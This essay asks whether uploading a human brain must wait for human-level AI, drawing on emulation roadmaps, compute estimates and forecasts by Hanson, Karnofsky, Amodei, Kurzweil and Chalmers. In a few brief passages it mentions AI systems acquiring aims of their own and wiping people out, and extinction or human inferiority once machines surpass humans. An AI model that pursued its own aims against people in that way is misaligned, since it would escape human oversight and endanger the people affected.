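# Does Mind Uploading Wait for Human-Level AI? The Claim, the Definitions and the Forecasts

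## What it means to say that uploading waits for human-level AI

Mind uploading means transferring or copying a particular person's mind into a computer. Nobody can do it today. The usual proposal is whole brain emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) described this in *Whole Brain Emulation* as scanning a brain in detail and building from the scan a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Human-level AI is engineered AI, not copied from any brain, that matches people across a broad range of mental work. Many writers call it AGI, for artificial general intelligence, and they disagree about how capable an AI must be to qualify.

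Both technologies appear in accounts of a far future in which most minds live in computers. Some of those minds might be uploaded descendants, meaning minds that trace back to a scanned human, including the uploads themselves, their copies and any children they make. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) compared an upload deciding whether to make a copy with a parent deciding whether to have a child. AI descendants would be engineered minds that inherit our civilization but aren't modeled on anyone's brain. Holden Karnofsky's term "digital people", from Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, covers some of both. Karnofsky mostly means uploads, but would also count digital beings that were designed without imitating a human brain, if they had moral value and could deal with the world as skilfully as people do.

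Many of these accounts assume that human-level AI has to come before uploading. That assumption can mean several things, some much easier to defend than others.

### From a brain to an upload

The usual route has four steps: preserve the brain, scan it, translate the scan into a working model, and run the model.

Technicians would have to preserve the brain's structure chemically before anyone could image it, because the details that matter are tiny. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons (nerve cells), joined at more than 100 trillion synapses, the contact points through which one neuron influences another. Liu and Writer, in a script for the video channel Rational Animations, give the example of Nectome, a company that has preserved animal brains with chemicals called aldehydes and deep cold.

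In the scanning step, machines cut the preserved brain into extremely thin sections and photograph each one, typically with an electron microscope. This destroys the brain.

Translation has two parts. Software first has to trace each neuron from section to section and find its synapses, which yields a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections. Modellers then have to work out how each neuron responds to its inputs and how its connections change as the brain learns. The connectome alone doesn't show them this. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, points out that a faithful emulation of the whole roundworm *C. elegans* is still out of reach, even though the animal has only 302 neurons and biologists have had its wiring diagram for almost forty years.

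Running the model takes a very large computer and a simulated or robotic body with surroundings to act in. Hanson thought an upload with no connection to the world would probably go mad.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adds a stage to this route before preservation, in which researchers record the living brain's activity, because a map of the wiring alone doesn't show how the neurons fire. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) called the slice-and-scan method destructive uploading and described two alternatives. In gradual uploading, tiny devices would replace neurons one at a time. In nondestructive uploading, some future kind of imaging would record the brain and leave it intact. Chalmers thought a good enough upload would very likely be conscious, but was unsure whether a person would survive destructive uploading.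 These questions about consciousness and survival have little bearing on whether the engineering has to wait for AI.

### Three readings of the claim

On the strict reading, uploading is impossible without human-level AI because at least one necessary step is beyond human scientists and any less capable software, however long they work at it. On the weaker, practical reading, people could in principle do the whole job, but without AI systems doing the research it would take so long that nobody should count on it. The third reading is only about timing: human-level AI will arrive before uploading, whether or not uploading needs it.

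An example with invented dates shows how much these claims differ. Suppose human-level AI arrives in 2035, and neuroscientists produce the first upload in 2070 using ordinary computers and specialised image-recognition software. The claim about timing is then true, because the AI arrives 35 years before the upload. The other two are false, because the upload would still have appeared in 2070 if AI research had stalled for good in 2030.

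In a variant of this example, the AI systems of 2035 join the work and bring the upload forward from 2070 to 2045. A historian would see human-level AI, then ten years of AI-led neuroscience, then the first upload, whether uploading had depended on AI or AI had only sped it up by 25 years. So the order in which the two technologies arrive doesn't show whether either of the stronger readings is true. That depends on what would happen to brain emulation if engineered AI never reached the human level. If the upload would then come in 2600 rather than 2070, the practical reading is true and the strict one is still false.

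The practical reading therefore depends on how long a wait is too long. Someone who hopes to be uploaded before dying will draw the line at a few decades, while someone thinking about the next thousand years may not mind waiting three centuries.

Karnofsky's view is close to the practical reading. He wrote on Cold Takes that neuroscience seems nowhere near ready for uploading, and called the remaining work "potentially a very long road, but not an endless one". He expected digital people within decades anyway because he thought advanced AI could dramatically speed up research. The 2026 memo is mainly about timing. It predicts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, and says a human emulation is unlikely before then. But it also says that spending on the scale now going into AI would meaningfully shorten the wait for emulation, which would be an odd claim if only human-level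 AI could do the work.

The strict reading is the hardest of the three to support. Sandberg and Bostrom's working hypothesis was that emulation takes little understanding of the brain as a whole, only detailed data about its parts and the local rules by which they change. They granted that researchers would need some idea of how the brain functions, if only to know which data to collect. If they are right, nobody has to work out how intelligence works first, and the remaining problems look like larger versions of ones that laboratories already work on. But nobody has emulated a human brain, or even a mouse's, so the hypothesis is untested at that scale. Sandberg and Bostrom also list the assumption that scientists can understand the brain's components well enough to simulate them accurately. If that turned out to require something more intelligent than human researchers, the strict reading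 would be true.

The claim that uploading needs AI is also weaker than the claim that it needs human-level AI, and the weaker claim is close to certain. In one project that mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent more than three and a half hours per neuron correcting the software's tracing errors. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours by the memo's estimate, or roughly 150 million people working full time for a year. Software has to take over nearly all of that labour. But software that traces neurons need not be able to write a contract or plan an experiment, and Liu and Writer expect that specialised systems built on today's neural networks could do the translating.

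Human-level AI would not be enough by itself on any of the three readings. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, judged uploading almost certainly possible in principle but probably more than five to ten years away even after powerful AI exists. The memo estimates that it could take as little as a year or so. There would still be a delay, because tissue has to be fixed, cut and imaged, and the methods tested on animals, however capable the AI planning the work is.

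### An upload would itself be a human-level machine

There is a trap in the wording of the claim. Hanson defined an upload in 1994 as "software with human-level intelligence", made with little understanding of how the brain works above its lowest levels. His comparison was with porting, the programmer's term for moving a program to a new kind of machine. A programmer can port a program without knowing how it works, provided she understands the language it was written in. On this view a working emulation of a human brain would be able to do what a human can do, and would pass any test of human-level AI that looked only at ability. (A test that also looked at cost might be another matter: the 2026 memo puts the needs of a single early emulation at 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips.)

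If emulations count as human-level AI, then "no uploading before human-level AI" is true by definition but uninformative, because the first upload would itself be a human-level AI. Some authors use the term this broadly. In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2019) treated brain emulation as one of several routes by which people might first reach human-level AI, while allowing that superhuman AI might come first and achieve emulation. Both possibilities are coherent, but uploading waits for AI only in the second.

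So the claim has to be about engineered AI, which people build by programming and training instead of copying a brain. Today's AI systems are of this kind. Engineers call them neural networks, but *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the Zanichelli report and its companion material, stresses that their designs differ fundamentally from brains. Brain-inspired AI is a less clear case because it borrows principles from neuroscience, but it still counts as engineered because it copies no individual's brain, so no person's memories or character would carry over.

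### Generic and personal emulations

A team could succeed at whole brain emulation without uploading anyone, though people often use "mind uploading" and "whole brain emulation" as synonyms. A short entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines them as a single thing.

A generic emulation would be a working model of a human brain assembled from data on many brains. It might see, talk and learn as people do, but it would not remember any real person's life. A personal emulation would reproduce one particular brain, along with most of that person's memories and skills. Sandberg and Bostrom treated these as separate levels of success. At the "species generic" level, the model shows the full range of human behaviour and capacity to learn. At the "individual" level, its activity resembles that of the original brain more than that of any other. They listed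 a further level, "personal identity", for an emulation that really is a continuation of the original person, and left that question largely to philosophers.

A personal emulation needs a more complete scan than a generic one. Where data are missing, the builders of a generic model can fill the gap with typical values from other brains. This wouldn't work for a copy of one person, because much of what a lifetime of experience leaves behind is presumably stored only in that person's synapses. Imitating someone from records of what they said or wrote is no substitute either. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine a language model trained on a person's diary. It could pick up the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent something plausible. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

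Forecasts are often about generic emulations rather than copies of particular people, and readers can easily miss this. The 2025 report deliberately leaves out the question of whether an emulation would preserve someone's personality. Schons, one of the report's writers, published a forecast alongside it in *Building Brains on a Computer*. The 2026 memo reads that forecast as being about an aggregate brain whose connections stay frozen, so that it could not form new memories. *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, an article about the same report from the Allen Institute, a neuroscience institute in Seattle, says the emulation of a human brain is "likely a few decades away", but that doesn't mean anyone could expect to be uploaded by then. A personal copy might come soon after a generic one or long after it. A working generic emulation might speed up progress towards a personal copy,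 since it would be a machine of roughly human ability that could be put to work on neuroscience.

### Four positions

Karnofsky and others who share the common assumption expect human-level AI to come first and make uploading feasible by speeding up the science. Hanson's *The Age of Em* considers the opposite possibility, that the first truly smart machines will be working emulations of human brains, which he calls "ems", rather than engineered AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that partial progress towards an emulation would contribute to AI long before anyone completed an upload. Some people think AI systems would themselves be humanity's successors, with uploaded people playing little or no part.

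## The view that human-level AI comes first and makes uploading possible

The case for expecting AI first starts from a shortage of people who can do the research that uploading requires. They have to build better microscopes, find out how each kind of neuron behaves and test the resulting models on one animal after another. Each of these researchers takes decades to raise and educate. An AI system that could do the work would need training only once, and its owners could then run as many copies as their computers allowed, day and night, at more than human speed. If such systems arrive before most of the work is done, they will probably do most of it.

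### Why AI could do the science

Karnofsky, in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, built this argument around a hypothetical technology he called PASTA, for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". PASTA is AI that can do essentially everything people now do to advance science and technology. Computers already help with research, but Karnofsky thinks people are still the bottleneck, because machines can't yet do every part of the job and the human population grows slowly. PASTA would remove that limit. Some of its ideas would make PASTA cheaper to run, which would allow more copies, and those copies would produce more ideas. This loop doesn't require any copy to be smarter than a human scientist.

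Karnofsky says PASTA could be narrower than artificial general intelligence. He expects developers to train different systems for different jobs, such as writing papers, criticising designs or managing the work. Other systems would judge whether a paper was original or contained errors, and developers could use those judgements to train better paper-writing systems.

In the FAQ on Cold Takes, he guessed that computers of the time could already run a simulated person, and that a simple virtual body would be enough if it let the person talk, read and type. He thought the hardest part of uploading was observing the brain well enough to work out which details matter. PASTA would automate that kind of research, so he concluded that it could "lead quickly to something like digital people". In 2021 he put the chance of AI roughly like PASTA at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two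 thirds by 2100. He didn't estimate how long digital people would take after that.

The weak point is the word "quickly". AI that did everything scientists do, but at the same speed and cost, would fit the definition of PASTA and might speed science up only a little. Karnofsky's argument depends on a large speed-up, in work on real tissue as well as in thinking and writing, and on somebody choosing to use the AI to work on the problem. The other outcome he describes is technology capable of wiping people out, either in human hands or because the AI systems had acquired aims of their own.

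Karnofsky's argument supports the practical reading, but it requires less than the usual version does. In his argument, uploading waits for automated research, which might arrive before human-level AI.

### How much experiments would slow it down

Amodei tried to estimate the speed-up in his October 2024 essay. He assumed AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which he thought could arrive as early as 2026, and asked what it would do for biology over the next five to ten years. He didn't expect it to transform everything within days, because building hardware and running experiments take time. But he also doubted that data and social obstacles limit science so much that extra intelligence would add little. He proposed asking, for each task, how much greater intelligence helps and how soon something else becomes the limit.

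Several things slow research in biology. Cell cultures can take days or weeks and animal experiments can take months or more, with no obvious way to speed them up. Clean data are scarce because it's hard to isolate one effect from the thousands of others in a living thing. Clinical trials add rules and paperwork. All these obstacles would limit a program that only analysed existing data. Amodei has in mind a virtual biologist that would design experiments, invent new methods and direct laboratory robots or human technicians.

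Amodei's estimate depends on where progress in biology comes from. He reckons that more than half of it comes from roughly one major discovery a year, often a new technique for measuring or altering living things. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. Money doesn't seem to have been the main constraint, since many successful projects began as small sidelines. Most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI systems could work on many at once.

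Ten times the usual rate means 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in a single year, because too many experiments and new instruments would have to work first time. Some facts can't be deduced and take several rounds of trial and error to learn, each with a minimum length. Beyond that unavoidable delay, he sets no firm limit and is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years. He admits that the estimate is loose, and it rests more on his experience as a biologist than on measurement.

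He applies the same reasoning to neuroscience. Researchers can experiment on an artificial neural network much more easily than on a brain, and he also expects some of what they learn to apply to brains. As an example, he mentions a mechanism that researchers found in AI systems before neuroscientists found it in mice.

Even so, Amodei thinks uploading will probably take longer than the five to ten years, because of "significant technological and societal challenges, even with powerful AI" that he doesn't spell out. On this account AI would be an enormous help and still not enough: a country of geniuses could work on the brain for a decade, cure most mental illness, and probably not upload anyone. (Some engineering estimates of the delay are much shorter.)

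If, as Amodei estimates, AI-led research covers 50 to 100 years of ordinary progress in the window, and uploading still falls outside it, then human researchers working alone would need more than 50 to 100 years to achieve it. Anyone who thinks a century is too long to wait could take this as support for the practical reading, but only if the obstacles are scientific. Laws or public revulsion could also delay uploading, and those delays would be little guide to how long the neuroscience takes. Amodei commits himself only to the claim that powerful AI will come first. Nothing in his essay suggests that people could never do the work themselves.

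### Kurzweil's dates

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and a researcher at Google, has put dates on the whole sequence. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he expects AI to pass the Turing test by 2029. A machine passes this test if judges who exchange text messages with it and with people can't tell which is which. Kurzweil thinks a machine able to pass a properly strict version would have to hide how far it exceeded people in most fields. He told Science Friday, a radio programme, that his original forecast had also covered AGI, a computer that can do anything a human can. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* quotes him as saying that the best humans might stay ahead for a few more years in skills such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays.

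Kurzweil expects people to connect the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, to computers in the cloud in the 2030s. According to a list of points from his book *The Singularity Is Nearer* on the longevity website Live Forever Club, he thinks that in the early 2040s microscopic robots called nanobots will be able to enter a living person's brain and copy the data that make up their memories and personality. Unlike slicing and scanning, this wouldn't require the person's death. He expects what he calls the Singularity around 2045, when people will have merged with AI and multiplied their intelligence millions of times.

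The 2029 date rests mainly on the falling price of computing. By Kurzweil's figures, a dollar in 2023 bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation, or a doubling roughly every sixteen months. He attributes this to a "law of accelerating returns", by which each generation of information technology makes the next easier to design. Chalmers (2010) objected to forecasts of this type in *The Singularity*, arguing that the main obstacle to AI was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

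That was a reasonable objection in 2010, but the forecast has held up well. Kurzweil first made it in 1999, when many observers thought no machine would ever pass the test. A 2018 survey of AI experts still gave an aggregate date of around 2060 for "human-level machine intelligence". On the forecasting website Metaculus, the consensus was in the 2040s or 2050s when he began drafting the book. It had moved to 2029 by May 2022 and later dipped as low as 2026, which, he noted, made him one of the slower forecasters. Other people's forecasts have moved towards his, and in late 2026 the date no longer looks early. But that isn't the same as the event happening, and the definitions behind the dates differ.

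The later dates depend on different technology. Kurzweil expects engineers to build the brain links of the 2030s with the aid of superhuman AI, so this step relies partly on the one before, and also on machines that nobody has built. His evidence is more modest. In remarks that NAB Amplify reported, he pointed to implants for people who can't communicate through their own bodies, and said these needed to get faster. The list from Live Forever Club includes a programme at DARPA, the American defence research agency, that aims to record from a million neurons at once, or about one in every 86,000 neurons in a human brain.

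Copying a brain in the early 2040s requires a computer to run the copy and nanobots to make it, and Kurzweil's record on these is uneven. Rathi (2022), in *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, summarised the calculation in Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. A brain has about 10¹⁶ synaptic events per second, and simulating each one takes about 1,000 calculations, so a detailed emulation needs around 10¹⁹ calculations per second. Kurzweil thought that 10¹⁶ would be enough to reproduce what each region of the brain does, and expected computers to reach this by 2020, which they did. By the end of 2021 the fastest supercomputer managed nearly 5 × 10¹⁷, still short of the 10¹⁹ needed for a detailed emulation.

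According to Rathi, Kurzweil predicted in his 2005 book that nanobots would scan living brains in the 2020s. In his 2024 book, he expects the atom-by-atom manufacturing needed to build them in the 2030s, and the copying of a person later still. His forecasts about computing have therefore been much more accurate than his forecasts about scanning. His upload date depends on both, so he could be right about AI in 2029 and still be wrong about nanobots in 2042.

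The 2045 forecast is also based on computing. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument of Kurzweil's 2005 book. In that argument, a thousand dollars buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s, when the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing. This spending would add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second of capacity each year. To get a date from such totals, Kurzweil had to guess how much machine computation it would take to transform society. These figures don't establish how long it will take to map a brain. BioEdge's *Mind the gap* quotes Kenneth Miller, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, as saying in the *New York Times* that nobody has a realistic estimate of when researchers will have connectomes the size of a brain.

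Kurzweil's sequence supports the claim about timing, because AI arrives more than ten years before the first copy of a person. It also gives some support to the practical reading, since superhuman AI helps to build the brain links, but none to the strict reading. In Rathi's account of the 2005 book, brain modelling would also help AI, as researchers would scan and model the regions of the brain and use the models as a way of reaching AGI.

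### What superintelligence would add

Most of Chalmers's paper is about what happens after machines reach human-level intelligence. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after, and AI++ soon after that, where "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each step can fail because of what he calls defeaters, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop.

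Chalmers gives two arguments for the first step. One is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some foresight, should be able to produce it faster. The other is that the brain is a machine, that we will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would be an AI. He doesn't claim that uploading is impossible until engineered AI exists, and that claim would be inconsistent with his second argument, which makes brain emulation a possible route to AI.

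The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. If they use machine learning, they can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer to get a smarter system. Emulation is less promising, because making a copy of a brain more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. But Chalmers thinks emulated people running on faster hardware, or in large groups, might find another method that does lead to AI+.

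Chalmers bases the step from AI+ to AI++ on an argument that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. A machine more intelligent than any human will be better than humans at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than itself, which can do the same. The argument depends on the assumption that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers grants that this assumption could fail. If a 10% gain led to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain would be about 21%, far short of superintelligence.

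In the paper, Chalmers presents uploading as a way for people to keep up with AI. He sees four possibilities for humans in a world with AI+ or AI++: extinction, isolation, inferiority or integration. He prefers integration, which in the long run probably means leaving the biological brain behind. He allows that enhanced uploads might be how people first reach AI+, or that uploading might come afterwards, perhaps because designers made AI+ systems value human enhancement. One of his maxims for handling the transition is "Human-based AI first (if possible)", meaning AI that starts from human brains. He leaves the order open, so his paper doesn't support even the claim about timing. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but thought it more likely than not by 2100.

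AI might make the greatest difference for people who die before uploading exists. Chalmers considers freezing the brain after death, in the hope that technology developed after an intelligence explosion could revive or upload it. For people whose brains nobody preserved, he suggests "reconstructive uploading", in which a superintelligence would rebuild a person from any available records, such as brain scans, genetic material, videos, writings and other people's memories. Chalmers thinks a superintelligence could reconstruct much of the person even from limited records, because human brains have a great deal in common and it would only have to work out what was distinctive about one of them.

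The strict reading is plausible for this kind of uploading, because it's hard to imagine a human team working out the organisation of someone's brain from letters and home videos. But the task would require superintelligence, and human-level AI might do no better than the team. No amount of intelligence could recover a childhood event that left no trace in the records. Chalmers also worries that a reconstruction that matches one twin might match the other just as well, which makes it hard to see why it should be either of them. He remains unsure whether a person could survive in this form.

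### Whether uploading has to wait

Karnofsky, Kurzweil and Amodei all expect AI to arrive before uploading and to speed up the science. Their reasons are fairly good. But the fact that AI would help doesn't mean uploading must wait for it, unless research without AI would take unacceptably long.

Karnofsky comes closest to supplying that premise when he says that neuroscience is nowhere near ready. But he also wrote on Cold Takes that there is no good way to forecast when it will be, so his remark doesn't show that the wait will last centuries. Miller's objection to Kurzweil has the same limitation. Amodei's figures imply a wait of more than 50 to 100 years, but only if the obstacles he left unnamed are mostly scientific. The premise is plausible, but nobody in this group has established it.

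The argument also requires that the help come from human-level AI. But Amodei's own proof of principle is AlphaFold, which he describes as a narrow tool in a narrow domain. It predicts the shapes of proteins, and it outperformed decades of modelling by physicists and biologists. If similar tools take over parts of brain emulation one at a time, as software for tracing neurons has begun to do, there may be no point at which the arrival of human-level AI suddenly makes uploading possible.

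Funders could also choose to wait for AI, and here the case for AI is stronger. Suppose AI will soon make some kind of research ten times as fast. A year of that research done by people beforehand then saves only about five weeks, and a funder might sensibly spend the money on something else. But AI can't speed up some experiments. If researchers have to follow a group of animals for five years, starting now instead of when the AI arrives could bring the first upload forward by as much as five years. On Amodei's account, slow experiments like this would hold up neuroscience once intelligence was plentiful, so there is least reason to delay them.

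## The view that brains can be emulated without human-level AI

The 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation does not require human-level AI to be built first. Sandberg and Bostrom expected neuroscientists, microscope builders and programmers to do the work, with a great deal of automation. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson went further, arguing that brain emulations ("ems") would probably arrive long before engineered AI reached the human level.

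### Copying the parts without explaining the whole

The roadmap's working hypothesis, that emulation takes little understanding of the brain as a whole, relies on a distinction between knowing how a brain fits together and knowing why it works. A researcher might know how a patch of cortex is wired and how each cell in it responds to a signal without knowing what the patch is for. If a model of the cells is accurate, intelligent behaviour should appear whether or not anyone can explain it. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of rhythmic firing, which may help the brain link separate pieces of information. If the rhythms arise from the properties of the cells, an accurate model will produce them without a programmer adding them.

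The science writer John Horgan asked Hanson in an interview why engineers should be able to emulate brains when scientists can't explain them. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson replies that explanation is a matter of degree. Engineers already make working replacements for some of the organs that exchange signals with the brain.

When researchers copy a brain without explaining how it works, all the difficulty lies in understanding its parts, and there are many of them. In 2008 biologists knew of about ten major neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons, more than 200 neuromodulators, which adjust how neurons respond, and many receptors whose matching chemical they hadn't found. They were matching seven or eight of these receptors a year, and Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that at this rate they would finish in about twenty years and discover some 50 more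 transmitters on the way. This is ordinary human science with a foreseeable end. But emulating a brain also requires knowing how strongly each chemical acts, and on what, which the roadmap calls a sizeable challenge.

Emulation also requires a level of detail below which modellers can stop. Someone emulating an old computer can ignore the electric currents in its circuits because only the logical operations affect what the program does, but a model of a turbulent fluid has to include the small eddies because they change the large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom call the existence of such a level "scale separation", and they list whether the brain has it as an open scientific question. If the brain is more like the turbulent fluid, emulation may be infeasible. Human-level AI couldn't change that fact about the brain, though it might discover it sooner.

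Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation had one advantage over AI research, which they believed had no clear measure of how far it was from success. Emulation has a natural series of tests, starting with a worm, then an insect or a snail, a mouse, a larger mammal and finally a person. Researchers could train the snail before scanning it and check whether the emulation remembered its training.

They were less confident about who would pay. Computers get faster because millions of customers want them to, but hardly anyone outside the field needs to scan an entire brain or work out what a neuron does from a picture of it. The roadmap's forecasts are weakest for these steps because so few people work on them. More money could fairly easily buy more microscopes, but it's a much less reliable way to fill gaps in neuroscience. So even if people could do all of this without AI, it might take them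 a very long time.

### How much detail, and how much computing

Nobody knew in 2008 how detailed an emulation would have to be, so Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed at different levels of detail. They adapted an eleven-level scale from John Fiala, a participant in the 2007 Oxford workshop that led to the roadmap. At level 1 the model consists of high-level information-processing modules, much as in early AI, and at level 11 it includes quantum interactions between molecules. More detailed levels require less understanding but more computing power. The table covers the levels for which the roadmap gives a processing total.

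| Level | What the model keeps track of | Calculations per second | Earliest year for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 to 2023 |
| 4 | The firing of individual neurons and the state of their synapses | 10¹⁸ | 2019 to 2042 |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10²² | 2033 to 2068 |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2044 to 2087 |
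| 7 | Concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes | 10²⁶ | 2048 to 2093 |
| 8 | The states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2052 to 2100 |
| 9 | Where those complexes sit inside the cell | 10³⁰ | 2063 to 2119 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 to 2201 |

The level 5 figure, for example, assumes that the brain's neurons are divided into 10¹⁵ small compartments, each needing about 1,000 calculations per step, with 10,000 steps for every second of brain time. The earlier date in each row assumes that computing gets ten times cheaper every 3.7 years, based on the trend for supercomputers. The later date assumes 6.4 years, based on the trend for ordinary machines. A project with a billion dollars could start 11 to 19 years sooner.

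Most people at the workshop expected that an emulation would need a level of detail between 4 and 6. Two were more hopeful about simpler models, and two suspected that early emulations would need some elements from level 8 or 9. The computing power required differs ten-million-fold between levels 4 and 6. These figures are for an emulation that runs as fast as a living brain. One that ran at a thousandth of the speed would need about a thousandth of the processing power.

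The most optimistic date for level 4 was wrong. Even the fastest supercomputer of 2021 fell short of that level, and it cost far more than a million dollars. Such an error weakens the argument only slightly, because on these trends a tenfold shortfall in computing power delays the date by only about four to six years. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is detailed enough, computers should be able to run a human emulation before the middle of the century. This conclusion assumes that the scan and the model are available, unlike Sandberg's later estimate of the date for emulation itself.

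*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* also discusses what would happen if AI came first. Powerful AI could greatly speed up neuroscience, but it would also remove some of the reasons for emulating a brain, since anyone who only wanted a machine that thinks would already have one. The paper also says that what researchers learn about the brain's circuits might help AI, which is the basis of a separate objection. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, has a group working on a revised roadmap.

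### Hanson's estimate for engineered AI

Hanson's argument, unlike Sandberg and Bostrom's, includes an estimate of when AI will arrive, which started with an informal survey. He was an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, and in 2012 he returned to a conference in his old field, the use of probability in AI. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he reports asking a few people with twenty years' experience how far the field had moved toward human-level ability in that time, as a percentage of the distance from where it started. They agreed with his own guess of 5 to 10%, and none of them had noticed any acceleration.

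If a field covers 10% of the distance to human-level ability in 20 years, the whole distance takes 20 ÷ 0.10 = 200 years at that rate. At 5% it takes 400. Twenty years have already passed, so 180 to 380 remain. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimated that half the subfields of AI would take two to four centuries to reach the human level. He thought a broadly capable AI would take longer, since it would probably need human-level ability in most subfields.

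He kept asking people until 2017, and their answers varied widely. Claire Cardie said in 2013 that natural language processing had come 20% of the way, which implies another 80 years. Thore Husfeldt put progress on explanations that people can understand at less than 0.5%, which implies about 4,000 years. Boi Faltings said that programs that solve constraint problems, such as timetabling, had passed human ability twenty years earlier.

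The later answers also gave reason for caution. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), a table of the responses that its compilers kept updating, lists four people who reported acceleration. Three of them answered in 2015 or 2016, and all three told Hanson that the speed-up had come within the previous five years.

Acceleration greatly affects a calculation like this. Suppose a field covers 5% of the distance in 20 years, but its pace doubles every five years. The field would need another 380 years by Hanson's method, but about 21 if the doubling continued.

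The forecast also depends on which experts are asked. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied the same arithmetic to Hanson's answers and to a larger 2016 survey of machine learning researchers. Counting from 2020, the median wait was 372 years for Hanson's group and 36 for the larger one. Hanson suggested that the gap might exist because he asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. That explains part of it, since the answers from the eight people in the 2016 survey with that much experience implied a wait of 142 years. But veterans may give longer estimates because they average in the slow early decades, and 67% of all respondents to the 2016 survey said progress was accelerating.

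### Ems first, engineered AI afterwards

Hanson thought ems could be ready much sooner. In a talk about the book, he said the computers, scans and cell models they need weren't good enough yet, but plausibly would be within about a century. The date depends mostly on how much of the cell's fine structure the models have to include.

Hanson argues that ems would then make the economy grow much faster. A factory today can turn out goods worth its own cost in a few months, but the world economy takes about fifteen years to double because nobody can manufacture workers. Once owners can copy a trained em as easily as a file, labour would grow as fast as machinery, and he thinks the economy could double every month. He draws some support from history, estimating that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every thousand years under farming, and every fifteen years since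 industrialisation. Another jump of that kind would fit the pattern, though he has only two earlier jumps to generalise from.

Engineered AI could therefore arrive very soon after the first ems, even if it requires centuries more progress at the current pace. Suppose AI is three centuries away at that pace. If the world economy doubles every fifteen years, that is 300 ÷ 15 = 20 doublings. Suppose also that ems appear halfway, after 150 years and ten doublings. Hanson assumes that AI advances in step with innovation in general, so ten doublings remain, but at one a month they take ten months instead of 150 years. He expects a typical em to run fast enough to fit a career of a century or more into each doubling, so the gap between the first ems and human-level AI would feel to them like at least a thousand years.

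The most common objection he heard was that the gap would last only hours. In this scenario, a million ems are each as good as the best AI researchers and run at a million times human speed. If AI research has so far relied on about a thousand average people, progress could be a hundred billion times faster, and three centuries of work would take a tenth of a second.

Hanson replies that the em economy would have to grow a great deal before it could pay for this team. An em running a million times faster costs at least a million times as much, so the team would cost as much as a trillion ems at human speed. He also argues that extra researchers bring diminishing returns. Where people have measured it, progress looks closer to proportional to the square root of the number of researchers, so a hundred times as many would produce only ten times the progress.

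The square root alone isn't enough to support his case for a long em era. Applied to the whole hundred-billion-fold increase, it still cuts three centuries to about eight hours. A team a thousand times smaller would take eleven days. His case therefore also requires that most useful innovation come from people in every industry improving what they do, rather than from formal research. Then a huge number of AI researchers would produce many papers but comparatively little usable AI. That may be true of the economy as a whole, but it's harder to believe of AI, where a handful of research groups have produced most of the recent gains.

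Ems might also help AI researchers by letting them inspect and alter a working brain. Hanson doubts that this would even double the pace, because he expects the copied code to be too tangled to read. If it did double the pace, there would be five doublings left instead of ten. Innovation would be slower if half of the em economy's growth came from making more ems, and ten doublings' worth would then take twenty months.

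### Whether ems could compete with other software

Hanson later developed an argument that depends less on ems coming first. He argued that new technologies replace old ones almost completely when they have a simple advantage that applies nearly everywhere, as air conditioning did in hot, rich places. Old technologies last where both the jobs and the tools vary a lot, so people still walk, build with wood and buy paper books. Mental work is about as varied as work can be, so he expected brains to remain the best tool for some of it long after computers had taken over the rest.

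Hanson thinks the main handicap of human brains is their hardware, which stays much the same while chips improve. Emulation would remove this handicap by running brain software on the same chips as other software. He also thinks brain software is unusually well integrated, whereas engineers build programs from separate modules, which makes the programs quicker to write but also quicker to become obsolete. He therefore expected cheap emulations, or "ems", to win back many of the jobs that people had already lost to machines.

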